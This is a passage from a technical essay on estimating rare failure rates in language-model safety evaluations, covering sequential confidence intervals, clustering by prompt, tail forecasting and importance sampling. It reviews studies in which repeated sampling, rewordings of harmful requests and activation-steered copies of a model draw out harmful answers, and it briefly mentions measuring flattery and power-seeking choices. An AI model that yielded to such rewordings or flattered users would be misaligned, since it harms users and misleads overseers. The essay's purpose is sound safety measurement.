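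Knowing that the rate is either zero or above some minimum would also help. If the minimum were 1%, we could conclude from 299 rollouts without the event that it is impossible, with at most a 5% chance of error. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that finite samples can't rule out an unseen outcome unless we know such a minimum or know which outcomes are possible. I know of no reason to assume a useful minimum for a language model's failures.

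Without a minimum, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Suppose we start with a 50% belief that the event is impossible and, if it is possible, consider all rates between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After 1,000 rollouts without the event, the probability that it is impossible rises to 99.9%. But if the only possible nonzero rate is one in 100,000, the same rollouts raise that probability from 50% to 50.2%. The first prior leads to near certainty only because, under that prior, an event that can happen is probably common.

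If an earlier version of the model is similar enough to the current one, its results can also justify a lower limit, through a prior like the one in the previous section.

Kaur shows how prior odds affect the required number of trials. Suppose the failure rate is either p or half of p. Each trial without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). Suppose also that a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the odds start even, failure-free trials must reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100 before release is worthwhile. That takes 915 trials for p = 0.01 and 9,204 for p = 0.001. If other evidence has already made the odds ten to one against the higher rate, a further factor of 10 is enough, which halves the required trials to 458 and 4,602.

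### Why stopping on a good result breaks the interval

The sample sizes so far were fixed in advance. In practice, people watch the results arrive and are tempted to stop as soon as the interval looks good.

Take the evaluator who wants to show that a rate is below 1%, and suppose the true rate is exactly 1%. A test of 299 rollouts wrongly passes the model 5.0% of the time. But this evaluator keeps going after a failure, and stops whenever the one-sided limit falls below 1%. The model can now pass with no events at 299, at most one at 473, at most two at 628 or at most three at 773:

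| Rollouts so far | Events allowed | Chance that the model has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

Each of these tests is valid alone, but the model gets four chances at a lucky result, and the evaluator keeps the first one.

With no limit on the number of rollouts, the model would eventually pass with probability 1. The observed rate approaches the true rate, but the interval narrows at nearly the same speed, and random fluctuations repeatedly push the observed rate outside the allowed distance. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the same problem for p-values, which eventually fall below any fixed threshold by chance if someone keeps collecting data.

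Even specialists often make this mistake. Kueffner and colleagues found it in most of the earlier work on their problem, where programs sample a system, compute intervals, and sample again if the intervals are too wide. They conclude that the mistake invalidates the published proofs of correctness.

### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An evaluator can check the results after every rollout and stop for any reason, because the interval at the stopping point belongs to the series.

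*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. Let δ be the total chance of error we accept, here 0.05. We divide it among all possible sample sizes, giving size n the share

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

These shares add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The interval after n rollouts is

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of values between 0 and 1 can differ from its expected value by more than a given amount. The chance that at least one interval in the series misses the true value is at most the sum of the shares.

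At n = 1,000, this gives p̂ ± 0.095. If we instead fix the sample size in advance, the whole 5% error probability goes to one interval, and the same inequality gives p̂ ± 0.043. Being able to stop at any time makes the interval 2.2 times as wide.

Neither is useful for a rate of a few per thousand, because Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the largest possible variance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes an alternative based on betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against a candidate rate p at odds that are fair if p is correct. If p is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so we reject any p for which this happens and keep the rest.

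One simple way to bet leads to a rule that needs only the binomial formula from the previous section. After x events in n rollouts, we keep every p for which

(n + 1) × P(X = x) > 0.05.

The table compares the resulting intervals after 1,000 rollouts, in events per 1,000.

| Method | No events | Three events | Allows stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 0 to 3.7 | 0.62 to 8.74 | No |
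| Confidence sequence from betting | 0 to 9.9 | 0.07 to 16.4 | Yes |
| Confidence sequence from Hoeffding's inequality | 0 to 95 | 0 to 98 | Yes |

With three events, the betting interval is about twice as wide as the fixed-size one, which may be acceptable for an evaluator who needs to monitor every rollout. Most evaluators don't need to. One who plans to look only after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 rollouts can divide the 5% error probability by four and compute an ordinary 98.75% one-sided limit each time. With no events in the first 1,000 rollouts, the limit is 4.4 per 1,000, compared with 3.0 for a single planned look.

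Some published formulas don't provide the guarantee claimed for them. In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Mohandas (2026) samples repeated answers to one prompt and classifies the rate of invalid answers as acceptable, unacceptable or still undecided. The three verdicts are a good idea, but the paper's bound is too narrow to hold at every sample size for rates near one half, so I would replace it with one of the sequences above.

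### How much early stopping saves

An evaluator who only needs to choose between two rates can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each rollout, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far at the higher rate by their probability at the lower rate. For error rates of 5%, the test stops when this ratio reaches 19 or falls to 1/19.

Suppose the two rates are 1 and 5 per 1,000. Each event multiplies the ratio by 5, and each rollout without an event multiplies it by 0.996. With no events, the test accepts the lower rate after 734 rollouts. It accepts the higher rate if two events occur within the first 70 rollouts. If either rate is correct, the test needs fewer than 1,250 rollouts on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 1,830. It tends to take longest when the true rate lies between the two. The test only indicates which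 rate fits better and doesn't provide an interval.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses this test to check whether a change has made an agent worse. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 100 to detect a drop of 10 percentage points. Bhardwaj expects the sequential test to need half as many, and reports that it used 78% fewer in experiments with five models. But *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) finds that the average saving can't exceed 75% when one of the two hypotheses is true and the fixed-size test has the same error rates. A saving of 78% is possible if the true rates lay well outside the range between the two hypotheses, or if the fixed-size test used more runs than necessary, but I wouldn't plan on it.

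Other methods stop when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when a 97% Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when further samples barely narrow it. Pilditch tested it on nine evaluations of about 200 questions each, with ten answers planned per question and a target width of 0.05. The program ran every planned trial and recorded where it would have stopped, so the scores at that point could be compared with the full results. Stopping early would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no scores, it would have skipped 59% to 84%.

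These savings depend on the original plan, since a larger plan leaves more to save. They also don't show that the intervals have the right coverage after stopping. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports that Bayes factors, a Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions, although Bayesian methods are often said to be unaffected by them.

Stopping once the interval reaches a fixed width is especially risky for rare events. With a uniform prior and no events, a 97% interval for one prompt is narrower than 0.05 after about 80 rollouts. An event with a rate of 0.001 would very likely not have occurred by then. As a safeguard, Optstop multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target if the estimated rate is below 1%. In the same example, that raises the number to about 420 rollouts, which still have a 66% chance of containing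 no event. The lowest rate in the main experiment was about 5%, so the safeguard never applied there, though Pilditch tested it separately.

*CELEUS* (2026) allows early stopping with a guarantee that holds whenever sampling stops. It draws questions from a large benchmark and uses a smaller model to predict the results on questions it hasn't yet checked. It reached an interval width of 0.05 with 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than a standard betting method. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, it needed 3,242 checked answers instead of 8,144.

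The comparison is with another method that allows stopping at any time. With a sample size fixed in advance, about 1,540 randomly sampled answers are enough for an ordinary 95% interval of width 0.05, whatever the score. An evaluator who knows the required precision can therefore do better by calculating the sample size and not looking at the results until the end. The guarantee in *CELEUS* is still valuable to people who will stop early anyway. In a simulation, an earlier adaptive method called Cer-Eval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, although its stated error rate was 5%, while CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time.

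Choosing questions by a rule instead of at random doesn't always help. In preliminary results on synthetic data, Hsu and Shekhar found that random selection was often competitive with several selection rules. Such rules can't help when every rollout uses the same prompt.

### A pilot and a fixed main sample

The formula for the number of rollouts requires the rate we are trying to measure. A two-stage design solves this with a small pilot, used only to choose the size of the main sample.

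Suppose a pilot of 2,000 rollouts has 4 events, an observed rate of 0.002. For a relative error of 20%, the formula gives

n = 0.998/(0.002 × 0.04) = 12,475.

The evaluator then writes this number down, runs all 12,475 rollouts, and computes an ordinary fixed-sample-size interval from them alone. The interval is valid because the pilot determined the size of the main sample but did not affect its outcomes.

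Adding the pilot's results to the main sample would break this separation and make the combined estimate too high on average. If the pilot has too many events by chance, the formula gives a small main sample, so the pilot's excess counts heavily in the total. If it has too few, the main sample is large and dilutes the shortfall. Leaving out the pilot discards 2,000 rollouts here, about 14% of the total, which seems worthwhile for a simple and valid interval.

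Four events are a weak basis for planning. The pilot's 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.1 per 1,000. If the true rate is at the lower end, 12,475 rollouts will give a relative error of about 38%, and the interval computed from them will be valid but wider than intended. An evaluator who can't accept that can run a larger pilot or plan for a rate below the observed one.

If the pilot has no events, the evaluator can't use the formula for n but can still calculate an upper limit on the rate, which is 1.5 per 1,000 for 2,000 rollouts. Showing that the rate is below 1 per 1,000 takes a main sample of at least 2,995 rollouts, or more if the design is to allow for a few events. But measuring a rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% would take about 100 million rollouts, so the evaluator would need a method that makes the event occur more often.

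## What changes when the rate covers many prompts?

Running each of 100 prompts ten times gives 1,000 rollouts, but these usually contain less information about the average rate than one rollout of each of 1,000 different prompts. If a prompt never triggers the event, its other nine rollouts only repeat the first result. Intervals for a single prompt don't account for this, so they can be far too narrow when used for an average over many prompts.

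### Variance between prompts and within them

Suppose the evaluator draws P prompts at random from a population, runs each one K times, and reports the overall fraction of rollouts with the event. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, use the same design to measure how varied a model's output is. The variance of the average has two parts:

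variance = B/P + W/(PK).

B is the between-prompt variance, which measures how much the event probability p differs from prompt to prompt. W is the within-prompt variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the population, which comes from the randomness of each rollout. More rollouts per prompt reduce only W's contribution to the variance of the estimate.

For example, let one prompt in ten have an event probability of 0.5 and the rest zero. The average rate is 0.05, and

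B = 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225

W = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025.

With 100 prompts and ten rollouts each, the variance is 0.000225 + 0.000025 = 0.00025, so the standard error is 1.58 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 rollouts as independent gives a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.69 points. An evaluator who made this assumption and observed a rate of 5% would report a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 6.4% instead of about 1.9% to 8.1%.

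The naive formula is wrong because it divides B by 1,000, although there are only 100 prompts. These 1,000 rollouts are as precise as 190 prompts run once each. Even with unlimited rollouts of the same 100 prompts, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

### Clustered standard errors

In a real test B and W are unknown, but we don't need to estimate them separately. The rollouts of one prompt form a cluster, and a clustered standard error treats each cluster's average as a single observation. If p̂ᵢ is the fraction of prompt i's rollouts with the event and p̂ is the average of these fractions, then with K rollouts for every prompt

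standard error = √(Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)² / (P(P − 1))).

The fractions vary because the prompts differ and because each fraction comes from only K rollouts, so their spread already includes both sources of variance.

Bootstrapping also works if we resample whole prompts. We draw 100 prompts with replacement from the 100 tested, keep all ten rollouts of each, and compute the average. We repeat this several thousand times and take the range of the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Resampling individual rollouts would break up the clusters and give the earlier standard error of 0.69 points.

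The right cluster is sometimes larger than a prompt. For example, an evaluator who wrote 100 prompts from ten templates should resample whole templates.

Neither method works well when few prompts trigger the event. A sample of 100 prompts from the population above contains ten triggering prompts on average, but has a 5.8% chance of containing five or fewer. With five, the evaluator would typically report a rate of 2.5% and an interval of 0.2% to 4.8%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. The Wald interval has the same problem when few rollouts show the event.

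If no event occurs in any of the 1,000 rollouts, both methods give a standard error of zero. The single-prompt formula gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.30%, which is valid for the average over these 100 prompts but not for the population. If 2.95% of all prompts triggered the event every time and the rest never did, a random sample of 100 prompts would have a 5% chance of including none of the prompts that trigger it. The limit that holds for any population is therefore 2.95%, and running the same prompts more often doesn't lower it.

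### A fixed test set or a sample of prompts

The between-prompt part belongs in the standard error only if the claim goes beyond the prompts tested. Someone who wants the average rate on 100 particular prompts has no uncertainty about which prompts to include. If ten of them have a rate of 0.5 and the others zero, the standard error with ten rollouts each is

√(W/(PK)) = √(0.025/1,000),

or 0.50 points. The naive 0.69 is too large for this claim, and too small for a claim about the population.

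| Claim | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average over these 100 prompts | 0.50 |
| Average over the population, wrongly treating rollouts as independent | 0.69 |
| Average over the population, clustered by prompt | 1.58 |

To estimate the first figure from data, we add up p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(K − 1) over all prompts, divide by P², and take the square root. This needs at least two rollouts per prompt.

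Published intervals often cover only the variation between reruns of the same prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, bases its intervals only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of harness (the program that gives a model its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for every pair.

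Messing recommends treating rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. That is good advice for anyone choosing a model for their own work, since their tasks will differ from those 89. A reader who only wants to know which model does better on the 89 tasks, with the same harness, can use the rerun-only intervals.

A clustered standard error also assumes that the prompts are a sample from a larger population. Developers can sample logged user queries at random, but somebody usually writes or selects the prompts in a red-team suite. The interval for such a suite describes a hypothetical population of similar prompts, which may have little in common with what users will ask.

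### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, much of the between-prompt variation cancels when we compare their rates. For each prompt, we subtract one model's observed rate from the other's and apply the clustered formula to the differences. We pair the results by prompt, so we don't need to match individual rollouts.

Suppose an update lowers the rate on the triggering prompts from 0.5 to 0.3, which lowers the average rate from 5% to 3%. If both models are run on the same 100 prompts, with ten rollouts per prompt from each model, the paired standard error of the difference is 0.91 percentage points. If each model had its own random set of 100 prompts, the standard error would be 1.88 points. The true difference of 2 points is therefore 2.2 standard errors with pairing and 1.1 without it.

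Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, before and after extra safety training, on 200 harmful requests with eight responses each. They resampled whole requests 5,000 times, keeping all the responses to a request together and comparing the models on the same requests. Their training method lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points for the reduction. For a variant of the method, the reduction was 1.7 points and the interval included zero.

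Pairing doesn't remove within-prompt noise. Latif and colleagues first compared the models with greedy decoding, and two runs with the same recorded settings ranked them differently. A model trained with a third method was 3.0 points less safe than the original in one run and 5.5 points safer in the other. With eight responses per request, the difference was 0.2 points, and its interval included zero.

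### More prompts or more rollouts

With the total number of rollouts fixed, the most precise estimate of a population average comes from running as many different prompts as possible once each. For the example population, 1,000 rollouts give:

| Prompts | Rollouts of each | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.77 |

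New prompts may be expensive, though, especially if an expert has to write them or build an environment for an agent. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a rollout, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

K = √(c × W/B).

In the example, W/B is 1.11. If adding a prompt takes the same resources as 20 rollouts, the best K is 4.7, or about five rollouts per prompt. If two models have the same average rate, the one whose rate varies less between prompts needs more rollouts per prompt.

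Messing tested different ways of allocating a limited number of model calls across 200 questions from MMLU. One plan was to ask every question three times in the same words. Another was to estimate the sources of variance with a small pilot, then use each further call where it would reduce the error most. The first plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the second's. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so repeating a question did little to reduce the error.

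A third plan asked each question once, and its error stopped falling when the questions ran out. The pilot-based plan then moved on to new wordings of the instructions and reached about half that error at the larger budgets. With V wordings, each applied to every question, a simplified form of Messing's formula is

variance = B/P + L/V + I/(PV) + W/(PVK).

L is the variance between wordings, and I is the variance from wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. Adding questions doesn't shrink L/V, where V is the number of wordings, so the variance of a test score from a single set of instructions includes all of L.

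Another drawback of running each prompt once is that it doesn't measure how the rate differs between prompts, although it does give a standard error for the average. Measuring that variation requires at least two rollouts per prompt, but only for a random subset of the prompts.

### Why an average can't give the risk of repeated use

Suppose a user picks one prompt at random from the example population and tries it ten times. The prompt has a 90% chance of being one that never triggers the event. Otherwise, the event occurs at least once with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 0.999. The overall chance is therefore about 0.10. Putting the average rate of 0.05 into the formula for repeated trials would instead give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40, which is too high.

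The 0.40 is correct for a different kind of use, in which ten random prompts get one try each:

| How the ten tries are spent | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| One random prompt, ten tries | 0.10 |
| Two random prompts, five tries each | 0.18 |
| Ten random prompts, one try each | 0.40 |

If every prompt had a rate of 0.05, all three rows would show 0.40. Both populations have the same average rate, so the average alone doesn't determine the chance of at least one event when users retry.

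If a user tries one random prompt n times, the chance of seeing the event at least once is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over the population of prompts, where p is each prompt's rate. This is never higher than the result of putting the average rate into the formula, so that result overstates how many users will see the event when they retry. But the average also hides the fact that anyone with a triggering prompt is almost certain to see the event within ten tries.

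To estimate this quantity, it's tempting to put each prompt's observed rate into the formula, but the result is too low on average. If x of a prompt's K rollouts had the event, an unbiased estimate for n tries, with n no larger than K, is

1 − C(K − x, n)/C(K, n).

For each prompt, the estimated chance of at least one event in n tries is the share of all possible groups of n rollouts that contain at least one event. With two events in ten rollouts, the estimate for three tries is 0.53, while using the observed rate of 0.2 directly gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.49. We then average these estimates over the prompts.

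No such formula exists when n is larger than K. A prompt with no events in ten rollouts might have a rate of zero or 5%, and the chance of at least one event in 100 tries is 0 at the first rate and 99.4% at the second. To cover 100 retries, evaluators must either run some prompts 100 times or assume something about the rates they couldn't measure.

### What one sample per prompt misses

Safety benchmarks often take a single response to each prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) first imitated this practice, then repeated the same prompts many times. Broadwater tested four models on about 225 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. With three responses per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure.

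Three responses without a failure are weak evidence about any one prompt. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of producing three responses without a failure. When a prompt's failure rate is unknown, three such responses give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 63%.

The second stage sampled 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe produced failures, and the failure rates of some models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two.

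The observed fraction of failures is correct on average for any number of responses, so Broadwater's further conclusion that small samples systematically underestimate the failure rate doesn't follow. Small samples do understate the number of prompts that can fail, because a prompt is counted only after one of its responses fails. They are also likely to underestimate the rate of any single rare failure. With three responses and a failure rate of one in 1,000, the estimate is zero 99.7% of the time and at least 33% otherwise.

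Angell and colleagues found harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 74.0% of requests. Their experiment also covered four other models. The share of requests with a harmful answer was 6 to 60 times as high after 10,000 samples as with one greedy answer. For Phi-4, it rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more after that. This can happen when one model fails often on a few prompts and the other fails rarely on many. For instance, a model that fails half the time on 1% of prompts will fail on about 0.5% of all prompts in a single try and 1% in 10,000 tries. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 tries on half of all prompts is safer in a single try, at 0.005%, but less safe over 10,000 tries, at 32%.

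### Rewording a request

Users rarely phrase a request exactly as a test set does. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without asking it to get around safety training. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version, using a modified model to reduce the number of samples needed. Rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording.

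The worst of 25 estimates may be the worst partly by chance, so the result needs a check with new samples. Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and drew 100 ordinary responses to the original and to the rewording with the highest estimate:

| Model | Original requests with a harmful answer | Worst rewordings with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
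| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The gap is too large to be just noise in the estimates. But it is the gap between an original prompt and the worst of its 25 rewordings, so it doesn't show that rewording usually makes a model less safe. Some rewordings also change the request. One original prompt describes disputing a card payment as a way to trick a shop, and the rewording leaves out the word "trick", which makes the request sound more innocent.

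Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles and tested them on 17 model configurations. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective style. They warn that a model's highest rate across styles is not its rate in deployment. Low rates can also mislead, because some styles encoded the request, and a model that can't decode it may fail to help even though it hasn't refused.

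Wording mattered much less in Messing's MMLU test, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the instructions. Those figures average over many questions, so gains on some can offset losses on others. The rate for a single request isn't averaged this way, and the rate of a rare failure can rise much further than an accuracy of 84% can. Messing excluded a fifth version that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

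A rate measured on one wording of a request is a poor guide to how a model handles that request in general. To estimate the rate across wordings, an evaluator can sample several wordings of each request and treat each request as one cluster when calculating the uncertainty.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Some of the prompts that a deployed model receives will probably have higher rates than any in the test. The simplest forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same population. If F is the share of prompts whose rate is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

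1 − Fⁿ.

With 1% of prompts above the threshold, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including one.

Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 rewordings. They estimated F from a random 30%, predicted the highest rates in samples from the other 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable. But the split appears to have been random over rewordings, which made the test easier than predicting rates for new requests. The chance that all 25 versions of a given request landed in the second group is about one in 7,500, so nearly every query in that group was a rewording of a request already used to estimate F. Holding out whole requests would show how well the method predicts new ones.

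This formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst prompt tested. For a higher threshold, the observed F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, even for a billion prompts. Jones and colleagues address this by extrapolating. They first find the rate that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, Q(n), which is roughly the highest rate to expect among n prompts. They then convert each rate p into a score,

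ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions, though not all. They fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

This means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a rate of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 0.001. The negative logarithm of the rate falls by a quarter between the two, so the method predicts that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n. The predicted highest rate is then about 0.0056 among 10,000 prompts and 0.021 among 100,000. As n keeps growing, the prediction can approach 1 but cannot exceed it.

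Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and computed the probability that a model would answer each query with one particular sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

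The extrapolation's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors of this size could be small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation, which is an important advantage for the extrapolation in safety decisions.

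They also forecast the chance of at least one matching answer in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, starting from 1,000. The average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. Since they had only 100,000 queries per substance, the largest simulated deployments repeated some queries, which slightly understates the true risk.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, their forecasts of the highest rate were off by 0.17 on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that rate would exceed 0.5. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with an average error of 0.05. The prompts for those questions were instructions for different kinds of assistant.

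All these forecasts assume that the queries in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution. Attackers who change their queries after each refusal violate that assumption, as do users who find new uses for a model. The forecasts also assume that the tail is smooth enough to infer its shape from the ten highest scores. If one query in a million contained a phrase that always triggered the event, a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it, and the fitted line would not reveal it.

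Jones and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. Their longest forecasts covered less than three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Their method also gives no uncertainty interval for its forecasts, so a developer who uses it should first hold out part of a large test set and check how well the method predicts it from the rest.

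## Can sampling from a modified model measure rare events?

Measuring an event that happens once in 10,000 rollouts to a relative error of 10% takes about a million rollouts. If a modified copy of the model shows the same event in one rollout out of ten, we can use the copy as a proposal model, sampling from it and correcting for the change. The proposals described earlier forbade tokens, so they needed a list of the tokens that make up the event. Here a detector (often a judge model) checks each finished rollout for the event, so the method also works for events like "gives harmful advice".

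### Counting each rollout by its weight

As before, each rollout has an importance weight w, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. A harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶ under the original and 10⁻³ under the proposal therefore counts as a thousandth of an event. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the rollouts in which the event occurs, divided by n, the number of rollouts. It is correct on average if two requirements hold.

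We need the probability of every sampled rollout under both models. Anyone with both models' parameters can compute these by teacher forcing, applying the decoding scheme used in deployment to the original model's scores. For a reasoning model, the probabilities must cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the detector reads only the answer. For an agent, the probabilities of an outside program's replies are unknown, but they appear in both the numerator and denominator of the weight, so they cancel as long as the program responds to both models in the same way. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns, but they didn't test either.

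The proposal must also be able to produce every output that the original model can produce and in which the event occurs. If the proposal gives one of these outputs probability zero, the output will never be sampled, and weighting can't correct for its absence. A top-k cut-off on the proposal can easily cause this. Without a cut-off, the requirement is met in theory, but the proposal can still give an output far too small a probability for it to appear in a realistic number of samples.

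### What makes a proposal efficient

It isn't enough for the proposal to show the event often. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into a part that comes from how seldom the proposal shows the event and a part that comes from uneven weights. Let r be the event's rate under the proposal. Let D be the variance of the weights among event-bearing rollouts, divided by the square of their mean. Then

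(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (r × n).

If all the weights are equal, D is zero, and reaching a relative error of 10% with r = 0.1 takes 900 draws. If D is 9, it takes 9,900. That is still about a hundred times fewer than ordinary sampling needs for a rate of one in 10,000, but a large enough D can eliminate the advantage.

The ideal proposal would produce only outputs in which the event occurs, and would raise the probability of each by the same factor. Every weight would then equal the event probability, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But we would need to know the event probability to build this proposal.

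### Mixing and choosing proposals

Angell and colleagues first shift the internal activations of a copy of the model to make the behaviour more likely. A stronger shift makes the behaviour more common but the importance weights more uneven, so they bring the copy closer to the original in two ways.

One way to limit the weights is to mix the models at every token, drawing from a weighted average of their next-token probabilities. If the original model's share of the mixture is 0.1, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 10. But a rollout of 50 tokens has 50 such factors, so its weight could in principle reach 10⁵⁰. Mixing whole rollouts gives a much tighter limit. If we draw each complete rollout from the original model with probability 0.1 and from the modified one otherwise, and compute the weights for that mixture, no rollout can have a weight above 10.

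The other way is to draw only the first few tokens from the modified copy. The original model generates the rest, so only those first tokens affect the weight. This suits behaviour that depends mostly on how a reply begins.

Varying the strength of the shift, the share of the original model and the switching point gives a large grid of possible proposals. To choose among them, the program draws a pilot sample of rollouts from randomly chosen settings, and a judge marks those in which the event occurs. The program then picks the setting that gives the marked rollouts the highest average log probability, weighting each rollout by its importance weight. Scoring a new setting takes one pass per rollout and no further sampling. But this method can favour only forms of the event that appeared in the pilot.

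### A claimed saving of 10 to 20 times

For the main test, Angell and colleagues used the five open models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. They used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal for each model, drew 1,000 rollouts per request from it, and compared the results with reference rates from 10,000 ordinary rollouts. Most estimates were close to the reference rates. They report that the method matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

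They also measured flattery and made-up facts in two of the models, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

The evidence is good for rates around 1 in 100, where 10,000 rollouts contain about 100 events. It is much weaker at 10⁻⁴, where they contain one event on average and the reference has a relative error of 100%. The comparison also leaves out every request whose reference was zero, so a request with a true rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is included only if its reference is at least five times too high. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their references are unreliable for very low rates. The experiment cannot confirm their lowest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4.

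The headline saving also leaves out the work of building and choosing the proposal. The omission matters a lot for a single request, but little when many requests share one proposal.

### A form of the event that the proposal misses

Suppose the original model shows an event at a rate of 10⁻⁴, in two different wordings. The proposal makes one of them very common and the other almost impossible:

| Wording | Rate under the original | Rate under the proposal | Weight | Expected appearances in 1,000 draws |
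|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Second | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 800 | 0.0001 |

For simplicity, every rollout with the same wording has the same weight. A thousand draws contain about 100 rollouts with the first wording and almost certainly none with the second. The estimate is about 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true rate. The standard error computed from the same draws is only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the evaluator reports a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

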